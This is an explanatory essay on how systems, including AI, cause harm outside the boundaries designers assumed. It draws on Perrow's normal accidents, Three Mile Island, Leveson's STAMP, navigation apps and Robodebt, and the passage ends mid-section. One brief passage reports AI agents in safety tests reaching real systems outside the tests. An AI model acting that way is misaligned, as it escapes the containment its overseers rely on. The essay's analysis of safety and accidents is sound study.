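# How AI systems cause harm outside the boundary their designers assumed

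## What a system boundary is and what it leaves out

A system boundary is the line an analyst draws between what designers specify, test and control and what they take as given. Anything outside the line that affects the system, or is affected by it, is the system's environment. Anyone who builds or tests an AI system has to draw this line, because nobody can test a model together with the whole world. Testers of a bank's credit model, for instance, usually work from a file of past applications, a score for each one and a record of who repaid. This boundary leaves out other banks, which may be buying the same model, and the applicants who will learn what raises a score.

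An AI system can pass every test inside its boundary and still cause harm outside it. Sometimes the harm affects a few individuals. Systemic harm is larger because it damages how a market, an information source or an institution works, and it can occur even when every user of the product is satisfied.

### Systems, hazards and accidents

Most of the vocabulary for describing system boundaries comes from safety engineering and predates modern AI. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to a hazard analysis method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, defines a system as a set of components that act together to achieve a common goal, and calls it "an abstraction conceived by the analyst". Someone analyzing an aircraft therefore has to decide whether the system includes the pilot or the control tower. Leveson and Thomas recommend that the boundary include the parts over which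 the designers have some control.

Leveson and Thomas draw the system boundary around what designers can control, and illustrate this with a nuclear power plant. Its engineers cannot control the wind and may have had no say in where the nearest city stands, but they can control whether radioactive material escapes. An escape is therefore the hazard, meaning a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. It is a hazard even if a favorable wind means that nobody is hurt. A loss is harm to something that the people with a stake in the system value, such as lives, property or a clean environment, and Leveson and Thomas allow losses to fall outside the boundary. Drawing the boundary this way is not in itself a mistake, but designers go wrong when they count only the losses inside it or assume that conditions outside will not change.

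The same handbook gives a small example of how this happens. A car-rental company in coastal Washington state had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Cars parked on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars during the crossing. Nobody could drive them ashore, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. The device met its specification, so no component had failed, but its makers had been thinking of cars on land.

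A system accident is one that arises from an unexpected interaction between parts. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who also called it a normal accident in *Normal Accidents* (1984), mainly had in mind small failures that combine, but such an accident can also happen when no part fails, as in the ferry case. Whether that case counts as a system accident or as harm to the environment depends on who draws the system boundary. The rental company saw the ferries as part of the environment, while the port authority saw cars and ferries as parts of one transport system.

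Two properties make such interactions more likely and worse. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts can affect one another in ways that are unplanned or hard to see. Tight coupling is a lack of slack or delay between parts, so a disturbance spreads before anyone can step in. For example, a ferry dock with one exit lane and another boat due is tightly coupled.

### A navigation app and a side street

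This example and its numbers are invented. Each weekday morning, 5,000 cars an hour drive into a town on the main road, and the trip takes 30 minutes. A route through a residential side street takes 22 minutes. A traffic light at the end of that street lets through 400 cars an hour, 100 of them driven by residents.

A company tests its navigation app on one driver at a time. Over several months, it records 500 trips that save an average of 8 minutes, with arrival estimates accurate to within a minute. These results are correct, and adding one car to a street with room for 300 more does not delay anyone.

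Then the app becomes popular, and 2,000 of the 5,000 drivers an hour use it. Each of them gets the advice that passed the test. Together with the residents, they bring 2,100 cars an hour to a light that lets 400 through, so the queue grows by 28 cars a minute. In less than two minutes it reaches 53 cars, and the wait at the back is 8 minutes, which cancels the entire saving. If the app takes ten minutes to detect the slowdown, 283 cars are in the queue by then, and the last driver will wait about 42 minutes.

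Live traffic data would correct the worst of this. If the app learned to balance the two routes perfectly, the queue would settle at about 53 cars, because at that length both routes take 30 minutes and no driver gains by switching. Apart from some slight relief on the main road, the app's users would then save nothing. The 100 residents who leave each hour would still lose 8 minutes each, or about 13 hours in total for every hour of the rush. *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017) reports the same levelling in a simulation, where travel times converged on a single value as more motorists used a routing app.

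The residents' lost minutes are an externality, which the textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) defines as a cost or benefit of one person's decision that falls on someone who had no say in it. The hazard is that more cars enter the street than the light can clear. On most mornings this only delays people, but if an ambulance needed the street, someone could die. The app and the traffic also form a feedback loop, in which a system's output changes its own later input. Some feedback loops amplify a disturbance, but this one dampens it because a long queue turns drivers away, though late data let the queue overshoot first.

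The harm also has a threshold. The street had enough spare places for up to 300 app users an hour, who would have had almost no effect on residents. *TASRA*, a taxonomy of societal-scale risks from AI by the Berkeley computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell (2023), gives the example of a bot that persuades one person to take a lunch break in Central Park, and that person has a pleasant walk. A million copies that persuade a million people would leave the park terribly crowded. Critch and Russell conclude that an AI system should adjust its behavior to the number of copies running, usually by being more cautious when there are many. A test on one user cannot show whether a system makes this adjustment.

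The effect is less regular in real cities than in the invented town. Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues (2026), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, simulated the morning rush in Florence, Milan and Rome with routes from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom, and raised the share of drivers who follow them from zero to 100% in steps of ten. In heavy traffic, a small share of followers cut carbon dioxide emissions. As the share grew, the gains often shrank and sometimes reversed, although in Milan Google Maps and the TomTom services still cut emissions by 19–22% at full adoption. In Rome, Bing Maps did best when 20% of drivers followed it, so a pilot with that share of drivers would have measured its best result. At worst, it raised emissions by 9.1% compared with nobody following it.

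In the simulation by Cornacchia and colleagues, unlike in the invented example, traffic moved towards highways and main arteries, away from small streets. News reports often describe the opposite. In *Traffic jam by GPS*, Schade, Savino and colleagues (2024) collected 90 news articles, each on a separate case of trouble that navigation apps had caused in a community, and 59 of them concerned traffic that the apps had redirected on to residential routes or shortcuts. Because they searched for such trouble, their collection cannot show how common it is. Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes for typical traffic, which leaves out live detours around a jam, and they could not include Waze, the app that drivers were using in some of the best-known news stories. Both findings may well be right, but for different roads.

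### Two ways to draw the line badly

The testers in the example modelled too little of the town and assumed that it would not change. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) names both errors. The paper is about "fair" machine learning, which tries to build models that treat groups of people equally, but the errors are general.

"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" defines the framing trap as the failure to model the whole system in which a social goal, such as fairness, has to hold. Its main example is the risk score that US courts use before trial to estimate whether a defendant will fail to appear. A vendor may guarantee that, if the court uses certain thresholds for low, medium and high risk, the racial disparity in treatment will stay below some percentage. In most places, however, the score is only a recommendation to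 a judge. Some judges follow it, some ignore it, and some depart from it more often for one kind of defendant than for another. Because the model leaves out the judge, the guarantee covers only the scores and not the decision that matters to the defendant, which is whether the court releases him, sets bail or detains him.

The ripple effect trap is the failure to see how a technology changes the behaviour and values of the setting it enters. Judges may defer to a risk score because it seems rigorous or resist it because a private company produced it, and their response may change over time. Defendants react too. One widely used score drew on a questionnaire that included a question about how many of a person's friends had been arrested, and an arrestee who sees the point of the question has a reason to lie. The purpose of sentencing can also shift. A dangerousness score serves one of the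 law's reasons for punishment, keeping dangerous people locked up, and may crowd out others that nobody has put into numbers, such as rehabilitation.

Adding the judge to the model as she behaved before she had the score would fix the first error but not the second. In the invented town, a test with all 5,000 drivers would have revealed the queue but not what people did next. The council might ban the turn into the side street, and commuters who used to leave early might start leaving at eight because they expect the app to route them around the traffic.

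Selbst and colleagues recommend a boundary that includes at least one technical and one social element, such as the score and the judge. They concede that a boundary around everything would lose the benefits of abstraction, and that nobody can design for every contingency. Where a setting is too complex to model, they would rather designers hold back. They also suggest pilot studies and work with experts in the field. This is sensible, although the Roman traffic example shows that a pilot can make a product look better than it is when its effects depend on scale.

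An analyst who widens the system boundary can still fail to ask some questions about what is inside it. Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, observe that researchers on automated vehicles treat the effects on traffic and road design as features to model but seldom ask whether such vehicles should dominate future transport. Some systems theorists use a method called boundary critique to question who draws the boundary and whose concerns it excludes.

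### Harm that nobody foresaw, and harm that nobody acted on

Critch and Russell sort societal-scale harms from AI by who caused them and what those people expected. They ask a fixed series of questions about each harm, and the answer that ends the series determines its type.

| Question, in order | Answer that ends the series | Type of harm | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is one unified group mainly accountable for the technology? | No | 1. Diffusion of responsibility | The 2010 "flash crash", in which many firms' trading programs interacted |
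| Did its creators expect a major effect on society? | No | 2. Bigger than expected | An advice chatbot that whole groups of friends follow out of their jobs and colleges |
| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | No | 3. Worse than expected | An email assistant that learns to make its users anxious, because anxious users accept more of its suggestions |
| Did they intend harm? | No | 4. Willful indifference | A firm that keeps a profitable testing system after its own staff warn about it |
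| Are they mainly state actors? | No | 5. Criminal weaponization | Terrorism |
| Are they mainly state actors? | Yes | 6. State weaponization | War |

Harm outside the assumed boundary belongs to the first three types. Deliberate harm does not, because a weapon that hits its target does its damage where its makers aimed it. Willful indifference is harder to classify, because it can cause harm through the same mechanism as type 3 and differ only in what the designers knew.

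Navigation apps show how an unanticipated harm may become a known one. In 2014 the Associated Press was already reporting that drivers using Waze were filling residential streets in Sherman Oaks, Los Angeles, according to Schade and colleagues. Three years later, transport researchers still counted the effects of routing apps among the "most un-anticipated" effects of information technology on transport, a fair enough description of the apps' early design. By then others were measuring them. *Negative Externalities of GPS-Enabled Applications* (Thai, Laurent and Bayen, 2017) listed rising traffic in cities beside highways as an unintended consequence and modelled the effects of more drivers following the apps. In Route Fifty's *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps* (2018), Alexandre Bayen, who directed Berkeley's Institute of Transportation Studies, called the problem "vastly overlooked"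 and expected it to get much worse.

None of this proves willful indifference. Critch and Russell ask what the creators expected, and a newspaper warning does not establish what a company's managers believed. But public warnings change the remedy. Better analysis before release might help against harm that nobody foresaw. Once the warnings are public, more analysis adds little, and the company needs a reason to act. Critch and Russell note that a firm already profiting from its strategy will find it hard to change course without some chance of exposure or outside intervention. With type 1, foresight may not be enough either, since every participant can see the harm coming but none can stop it alone.

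### Four views and what divides them

Perrow argues that some accidents cannot be designed out, because in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled, the parts will sooner or later interact in ways nobody planned, and extra safeguards add to the complexity. Leveson and Thomas argue that analysts can find hazards in advance if they model the whole control structure, meaning the people, organisations, rules and machines that keep a process within safe limits, and the information they exchange. A third view is that harm often occurs without an accident, because feedback builds it up in steps too small to alarm anyone. A fourth is that institutions will adapt, with courts, regulators and town councils noticing the damage and changing their rules.

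Perrow and Leveson disagree about whether dangerous interactions can be discovered beforehand. If they can in principle, the ferry case was a failure of analysis, and listing the places where a parked car moves would have prevented it. If they can't, the sensible course is to loosen the coupling or do without the system. On the feedback view, there may be no hazardous state to look for, because each day differs only slightly from the one before. In Critch and Russell's story of a fully automated economy that slowly stops serving people, the change is too gradual to prompt collective action.

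Safety engineers also disagree about whether to rely on control or adaptation. Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher, contrasts engineers' usual effort to prevent accidents with an approach he calls Safety-II, which relies on people's capacity to adjust to changing conditions. Leveson (2020) replies in *Safety III* that his description of the usual effort bears little resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. For harm outside the boundary, the answer depends on whether someone with the power to respond sees the damage while it is still reversible. Schade and colleagues found that most of the measures local governments took against app traffic, such as closing streets and banning turns, succeeded. Residents' own remedies were much less successful.

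## The view that some accidents cannot be designed out

Perrow built his theory on one accident, the partial meltdown of a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979. In his account, the operators followed their training and still could not make sense of several small failures in time. He thought better training and backup equipment make such accidents rarer but never impossible.

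### Three Mile Island

The core of this kind of reactor heats water in a sealed loop, where high pressure keeps the water from boiling. The hot water passes its heat to a second loop, where water boils into steam that drives a turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, with water at the bottom and steam at the top, controls the pressure in the sealed loop.

Around 4 a.m. the pumps feeding the second loop stopped, probably because a faulty valve had let water leak into an air line. The same leak had occurred at least twice before. Automatic systems shut down the turbine and, eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the reactor. Emergency pumps started, to carry away the heat a reactor gives off even after shutdown, but no water got through because two valves in their pipes were closed, probably since a test two days earlier. A yellow maintenance tag covered one of the two lights that would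 have shown that the valves were closed.

The water in the sealed loop grew hotter and expanded, and a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened to let some of it out. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open. Perrow, in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), counts at least 11 earlier failures of this valve at other plants and one at this reactor. After the earlier failure at this reactor, the company had installed a cheap indicator that showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close, not whether it had moved. The crew concluded that the valve was shut, and cooling water poured out for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

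Nobody in the control room could see the loss of water directly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains that the plant had no gauge for the water around the core, because in normal operation the vessel was always full. The operators judged the level by the pressurizer. That morning the water near the core began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the reading rose while the core was running dry. Emergency pumps had started to inject about 1,000 gallons a minute, but the operators saw the rising level and reduced the flow, because they had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely.

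Other clues did not help either. About 100 alarms went off within minutes. The drain pipe below the stuck valve was hot, a sign of escaping steam, but the pipe was usually hot because the valve had leaked for weeks. By the time someone closed a backup valve at 6:22 a.m., the top of the core was out of the water. According to Perrow, over half of the core melted.

In *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia entry, Perrow counts four failures at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The crew could easily have handled any one of them alone. They could not handle the combination because each reading they trusted was a reasonable guide in every situation except this one. A member of the president's commission noted that the operators had to decide on the water flow before they could know their decision was wrong.

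Babcock & Wilcox, which built the reactor, blamed the operators anyway, saying that one valve had stuck and the crew had not followed procedure. The president's commission blamed everyone, but the operators most. Consultants to the NRC attributed the operators' errors to poor equipment design, training and procedures. Perrow concluded that "The system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in the blog post *High reliability organizations*, 2019).

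The release of radiation was small. The NRC estimates that the two million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Perrow thinks luck kept the accident from being worse, and points out that only a newcomer's insight some two hours in saved the rest of the core. A defender of the plant could answer that the containment building worked as designed.

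### The warnings that nobody used

A harder problem for Perrow is that someone had foreseen much of this. In 1977 Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, described how a leak could raise the pressurizer reading, frighten operators into cutting the water and leave the core uncovered. The NRC received his memo that November and Babcock & Wilcox the following April. Nine months later, the company's engineers replied that they had already considered the issues he raised.

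In September 1977, the same type of valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the water. Their reactor was running at about 9% of full power, and they found the stuck valve before it did any damage. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox drafted a warning to every plant with this equipment, but it sat for months in the department that dealt with customers and went out only after Three Mile Island.

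Perrow replies that warnings are common and look significant only after an accident. Power companies were sending the NRC about 2,000 incident reports a year, and the commission had no workable way to analyze them. The right lesson was not obvious either. The new instruction to keep the water running proved dangerous at another plant several months later, and experts changed it to be closer to the old one.

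This saves part of his argument. The accident could be imagined, since Michelson had imagined it, but the industry failed to tell his memo apart from thousands of others. That is a claim about organizations more than about reactors, and it leaves open whether a better organization would have picked the memo out.

### Complexity and coupling

Perrow generalizes from the accident by classifying systems along two axes. The first runs from linear to complex interactions. In a complex system, one component serves several purposes, processes feed back into each other, and operators have to infer what is happening from indirect signs, as the crew did from the pressurizer. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one process to warm another is complex. An assembly line is linear, because a fault in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with a fault near the end.

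The other axis is coupling. The steam generators in Babcock & Wilcox's design could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 and 30 minutes in two other firms' designs. The Babcock & Wilcox design had a commercial advantage, because the reactor could keep running when the turbine stopped. Tight coupling often saves money in this way.

| Interactions | Coupling | Perrow's examples | When something fails |
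|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Loose | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, the post office | Staff can see the fault, and the work can wait |
| Linear | Tight | Dams, rail transport | Staff understand the fault but cannot stop it spreading |
| Complex | Loose | Universities, research firms | Surprises are common, but there is time to find a substitute or reverse a decision |
| Complex | Tight | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions | Staff need time to understand the fault, and the fault spreads first |

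Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled also pose an organizational dilemma. Tight coupling calls for central control, because events move fast and only people at the top can see the whole system. But complexity calls for local control, because only the people nearest the equipment can make sense of a strange combination of small faults. Perrow doubts that an organization can do both at once. He found that risky systems were usually too centralized.

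Adding a safeguard also adds a part that can fail or mislead. The indicator light that misled operators at Three Mile Island was a safety improvement. The staff there did not dare use a backup cooling system because it might leak, so they vented radioactive gas instead. An official of Babcock & Wilcox was reluctant to recommend a water gauge for the core because it would create other problems. At Chernobyl, in 1986, a test of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

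Even Perrow's critics accept much of this. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Leveson, Dulac and colleagues agree that redundancy adds complexity and encourages risk-taking. They cite the space shuttle Challenger, whose managers approved a cold-weather launch partly because each joint had a spare seal. The cold made both seals fail. But Leveson and her colleagues object that redundancy is among the least effective ways to make something safe. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove needless complexity or loosen the coupling, and none of these has to make the system harder to understand.

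Perrow's own advice is similar. If a system could kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate large areas, he recommends that society abandon it, scale it back sharply, or redesign it to be simpler and more loosely coupled. As examples of successful redesign, he cites the jet engine, which is simpler than the piston engine, and air traffic control, where separation rules added some slack. The main disagreement is over cost, because Perrow expects owners to resist changing the complexity and tight coupling that often make a system profitable.

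### From reactors to AI

*Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (Maas, 2018) argues that many AI systems may be even more prone to such accidents than nuclear power or aviation. Operators cannot see inside them and often cannot tell whether an error came from a sensor, the training data or an attacker. In financial trading or cyber defense, the systems also act faster than a person can step in, as in the 2010 flash crash. Maas also extends Perrow's point about safeguards. An automatic monitor or shutdown trigger can fail quietly or react unexpectedly, and its presence may lead people to trust the system too much. He adds that for some AI applications nobody knows what a near miss would look like, so there may be few early warnings to learn from, a problem that reactor operators have less often.

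Some of the systems Maas discusses are not tightly coupled. A risk score sent to a court, for example, has no effect until the court acts on it, and that delay gives people a chance to notice errors. For the more dangerous applications, he recommends reducing opacity or coupling, limiting a system's speed or autonomy outside its intended setting, and using varied designs so that systems do not all fail together. He warns against relying solely on a human supervisor, who may be there just to take the blame.

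Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, add two properties to Perrow's axes. Availability means that almost anyone can obtain and run a model, whereas few people can build a reactor, so things can go wrong in many places around the world. Incompleteness means that models work only up to some level of accuracy and in conditions like those of their training. Bianchi and colleagues ask whether anyone would accept a nuclear plant that worked correctly only 80% of the time. Their account of incompleteness draws on Chan's 2021 workshop paper *Loss of Control*, which also applied Perrow's theory to AI and stressed that models can behave badly on data unlike their training data.

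Both additions bear only indirectly on how parts interact, which is the center of Perrow's theory. An incomplete model makes small failures routine, and wide availability increases the number of systems in which those failures can combine. Several of the cases that Bianchi and colleagues cite, such as a translation program that turned "good morning" into "attack them", are ordinary failures of one component. Contrary to Perrow's advice, Bianchi and colleagues also rule out abandonment, because they consider AI too entangled with the economy.

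In 2023 they judged that AI models were complex but "not tightly coupled", because few systems fed one model's output into another, and they expected this to change. It has changed since, as developers now build agents, which are models that can run code, search the web, send messages and change files without waiting for a person at each step. Often one agent divides a task among several others and acts on what they return.

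Replacing clerks with AI agents can tighten the coupling between steps in a process. In a hypothetical company, one agent reads emails from suppliers, another updates the suppliers' bank details and a third pays the invoices. The first misreads a message about a supplier's subsidiary, and the money goes to the wrong account a minute later, although the second and third agents handled their input correctly. When clerks did the work, the same mistake would have sat in someone's tray overnight, and somebody might have recognized the supplier's name and caught it.

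The comparison with a reactor has limits, because software is easier to slow down. Bianchi and colleagues suggest a confirmation screen as one way to loosen the coupling between a language model and a car, and the company above could hold every payment to a new account for a day. But an agent is useful largely because it can act without asking, so its owner is in the same position as the buyer of a fast reactor. Containment is also a problem. The evaluator METR and the UK AI Security Institute have reported that AI agents in two separate safety tests reached real systems outside the tests in July 2026. Whether either case was a normal accident depends on whether the testers could have foreseen it. The same question applies to Three Mile Island because of Michelson's memo.

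### Organizations that rarely fail

The main challenge to Perrow came from researchers who studied organizations with dangerous technology and excellent safety records. Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts looked at air traffic control and at flight operations on aircraft carriers, and called such organizations highly reliable. They attributed these records to technical expertise, stable processes, a high priority on safety and constant learning. Karl Weick and his co-authors added habits of mind, such as a preoccupation with failure and deference to whoever knows most about the problem. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can stop a landing. This combination of central command and local control is an answer to Perrow's dilemma.

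*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) quotes a passage in which La Porte values Perrow's case studies as a corrective for decision-makers who make unrealistic assumptions about systems they nominally run.

Leveson and colleagues find the reliability school's evidence weak. Its researchers chose organizations because they had good records, which cannot show that their practices produced the records. They also observed carriers in peacetime, when a captain can cancel flying in bad weather with few consequences. The sailor's power to stop a landing works because stopping one over an empty sea is almost always safe. A pilot who abandons a landing at a busy airport may fly into the path of another plane. La Porte himself described these organizations as having nearly complete technical knowledge and stable processes. That description fits AI companies poorly, because their engineers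 often replace their models and cannot fully explain them.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents and near misses in the US nuclear forces. According to Perrow, Sagan found the reliability school's theory inadequate. Training was often ineffective, and the organizations failed to learn from accidents because their own interests interfered. Sagan later argued that backup systems may do more harm than good. A false alarm in 1979 closely fits Perrow's pattern. Someone loaded training data into the missile warning system just as a circuit at a ground station briefly failed, and the United States began to prepare for retaliation.

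Yet when Leveson and colleagues wrote, more than 60 years had passed without an accidental nuclear detonation. They point out that Sagan's near misses can be read as evidence of either luck or robust defenses. Near misses alone cannot settle the matter, because both theories predict them.

### Measuring the axes

Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist of industrial accidents, has argued that Perrow's two axes are too vague to measure. Leveson and colleagues make the same criticism in detail. They say Perrow gives a long list of features instead of a definition, then assigns a whole industry to one spot on his chart, although designs within an industry differ widely. For example, he classes space missions as tightly coupled, but spacecraft designers favor loosely coupled designs. Perrow himself admits in a footnote that he may have placed some systems according to how often they seemed to have accidents,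 which would make the theory circular.

Leveson and colleagues also object that accident rates do not match Perrow's chart. Commercial aircraft, which are in his dangerous quadrant, have a remarkably low accident rate, while mining and many manufacturing plants, which are lower on the chart, have a high one. A defender can reply that Perrow predicts only system accidents, and that miners mostly die from failures of single components. The reply is fair, but someone then has to decide after each disaster whether it was a system accident, and people disagree. Bianchi and colleagues write that Chernobyl unfolded much as Perrow had outlined, but Perrow says that neither Chernobyl nor Challenger was truly a system accident, because people made large and avoidable mistakes.

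The best answer to the charge of circularity is a test that measures complexity and coupling separately from accidents. Perrow reports that Wolf and Berniker (1999) devised such measures for the petroleum industry, and that their results supported and extended the theory. A comparison within one industry also meets Leveson's demand to compare systems with similar hazards. However, the test covers only that industry, and Perrow is not a neutral source because the theory is his own.

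### Military software

In *Machine Failing* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding tested the theory on cases that other writers had used to illustrate it or its rival. For each case, he asked whether the fault was an unforeseeable interaction or a problem that somebody already knew about.

In 2003 the US Army's Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The F/A-18 case fits Perrow's view fairly well. Patriot radars placed close together and following the same aircraft produced false missile tracks, a problem that would have been hard to discover during development. The Tornado case does not fit, because the system's trouble telling friend from foe had already surfaced in exercises, and pilots feared flying near it.

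The same division appears in the case of the USS *Vincennes*, the warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The crew believed the climbing plane was descending. The ship's computer may have given the airliner's tracking number to an American plane that was landing, a freak coincidence of the sort Perrow describes. But in the 1970s an engineer had argued unsuccessfully for a display that showed directly whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

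Ding's own explanation is that the military often hears from the people who will use its software only at the end of development, when changes are too expensive. He contrasts this with the planning software for the 2021 Kabul airlift, whose developers worked closely with users and fixed an outage within 12 hours. The airlift was a single mission, and all his cases are American. He also does not entirely reject Perrow's view, since bad procurement may be why armed forces end up with complex, tightly coupled systems. But his cases do undermine the claim that an accident was inevitable because the system was complicated.

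### What could prove the theory wrong

The claim that an accident will happen "sooner or later" is hard to refute without a date, but Perrow made a dated forecast in 1981. He counted at least 16 serious accidents or near accidents in the short history of American nuclear power and expected about 16 more in the next five years. This forecast is hard to score because "near accidents" is a vague category. The record on severity is clearer. The NRC still calls Three Mile Island the most serious accident at a US commercial nuclear plant, and says that the reforms after it made reactors much safer. Perrow later acknowledged that the industry might eventually make its plants highly reliable.

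Perrow also narrowed the theory's reach. Many people expected computer failures at the start of 2000 to trigger one another around the world. Repairs had removed most of the faults, but those that remained stayed isolated, and Perrow concluded that the world is less tightly coupled than he and others had thought. He wrote that his theory suits single, hard-wired systems, which may connect only loosely to one another. This matters for systemic harm because a market or a public service is usually a web of organizations with many ways around a failure. Agents that act on one another's output across companies could couple parts of that web more tightly, but how far they have done so is an empirical question.

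Perrow's view leads to testable predictions about AI. Among deployments with similar hazards, those that join many models and leave no time for review should have more accidents from combined small failures than those that pause for human review. Adding monitors should eventually stop helping, and investigators should keep finding combinations that no tester had listed. A fair test would require scoring the deployments before the accidents happen. If investigators instead keep finding faults that a developer had already recorded and left alone, as Ding often did, Perrow's theory would be the wrong guide to most AI accidents, and the remedy would be to act on recorded faults.

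## The view that hazards can be found by modelling the whole control structure

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, agrees with Perrow that accidents can arise from interactions between sound parts, but does not think this makes them inevitable. She argued in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) that such accidents happen because nobody adequately controls the interactions, and that designers can add the missing control. She calls her theory STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes).

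### Safety as a control problem

STAMP starts with constraints, which are limits on how a system may behave, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. Accidents happen when a necessary constraint is missing or nothing enforces it. Older methods instead trace an accident back along a chain of failures.

A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organization, enforces a constraint by acting on a process and receiving feedback from it. It chooses each action using a process model, which is its estimate of the process's current state. A thermostat's process model is a single number, the temperature at its sensor. If a nearby lamp warms the sensor, the room stays cold even though the thermostat, the boiler and the lamp all work.

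A process model can be wrong from the start because of poor training or a mistaken software requirement. It can also become wrong later if feedback is false, late or missing. Controllers at one level control those below, as when regulators set rules for managers and managers set instructions for operators. Reports are supposed to travel back up. Leveson and Stephanopoulos extend this control structure to legislation and the standards of insurance companies. An analyst can then examine errors in a board's process model of its plant in the same way as errors in a thermostat's process model.

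The theory suits software, which does not wear out the way a valve does. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) writes that software leads to losses when it does exactly what its developers intended in a system where that behavior is unsafe. She therefore judges risk by how well the controls can enforce the constraints rather than by the probability that parts will fail.

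### An explosion without a failed part

Leveson's main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after a short stop to replace its catalyst pellets. They warmed it with ethylbenzene, a liquid that everyone at the plant believed could not react with the pellets. It did react, releasing heat and gas. Liquid then rose too high in a nearby vessel, and an automatic system shut the outlet to the flare, where the plant burned off waste gas. The shutoff was meant to keep liquid out of the flare, but it also trapped the gas. The pressure rose too fast for the relief valves, and the reactor exploded, hitting two people with the blast and burning pellets.

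Every protective device had worked as designed. The belief about the pellets had once been correct. Scientists had shown that the original catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, but the catalyst's composition changed over the years and nobody tested it again, although similar incidents had occurred at other Shell sites.

The operators' actions seem less reckless given what they knew. They expected alarms and pressure swings during a restart, and their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising. They thought the reactor was starting too slowly, so they added heat. The control software was configured for normal running and gave them little help. Government inspectors mostly checked that Shell had the right documents.

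Perrow could call Moerdijk a normal accident. Leveson answers that somebody could have written down and checked the assumption that led to the accident. She proposes that designers record the assumptions that safety depends on and watch for changes that break them. Under her proposal, a change in the catalyst at Moerdijk would have prompted a new test.

### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for the Australian government's scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits, which ran from 2015 to 2020. It used automated arithmetic and no machine learning, so the harm did not come from a model too opaque to understand. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations.

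Under Australian law, a person's benefit depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office had only the totals employers reported, often for a whole year. According to the commission's overview, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), officials had compared the two sets of figures for years. Compliance officers picked about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contacted the recipients and, where necessary, required payroll details from their employers.

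The new scheme covered 866,857 discrepancies from three past financial years, and later budgets added five more years. A letter told each person to go online and explain the discrepancy. If the person did not reply, or confirmed the employer's total, the system spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given. It then treated any fortnight with too high an average as an overpayment, and the department could add a 10% penalty.

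In an invented example, a student earns A$13,000 in ten weeks of summer work and claims a benefit for the rest of the year, when she earns nothing. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, her earnings are A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit starts to shrink above A$300, the system calculates an overpayment for all 21 fortnights in which she truthfully reported no earnings. Professor Whiteford of the Australian National University, who wrote an expert report for the commission, explained on the policy blog Austaxpolicy that averaging works especially badly for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

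In Leveson's terms, the constraint was that the government must not demand money without evidence of an overpayment. Compliance officers had enforced this constraint, and the scheme largely removed them to save money. The table draws on the commission's overview and the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

| Controller | What it controlled | What it lacked or got wrong |
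|---|---|---|
| Cabinet | Approval and budget | The proposal omitted averaging and promised no change in how officials assessed income |
| Department of Social Services (DSS) | Benefit law and policy | It had legal advice against averaging, but a senior official avoided asking how the scheme could work without it |
| Department of Human Services (DHS) | Software, letters and debts | It treated an employer's total as proof of fortnightly income |
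| Australian Taxation Office | Earnings data | It started asking how DHS was handling the data only after a wave of press stories in late 2016 |
| Recipients | Corrections to their own records | Many never saw the letter, and the debt notices did not explain the calculation |
| Commonwealth Ombudsman | Public investigation of complaints | DSS held back its earlier legal advice, then gave a false account of it |
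| Administrative Appeals Tribunal | Individual disputed debts | DHS did not tell its members about earlier, unpublished rulings against averaging |

Recipients were in a poor position to take over the compliance officers' work. DHS deliberately left its compliance division's telephone number out of the letters to force people online. Its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, but DHS was now asking about earnings from up to five years earlier.

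The software also had ordinary faults. It sometimes deleted income that people had declared, or counted the same earnings twice because an employer's name did not match. Fixing these faults would not have stopped the software from averaging people's income.

### The warnings and the cost

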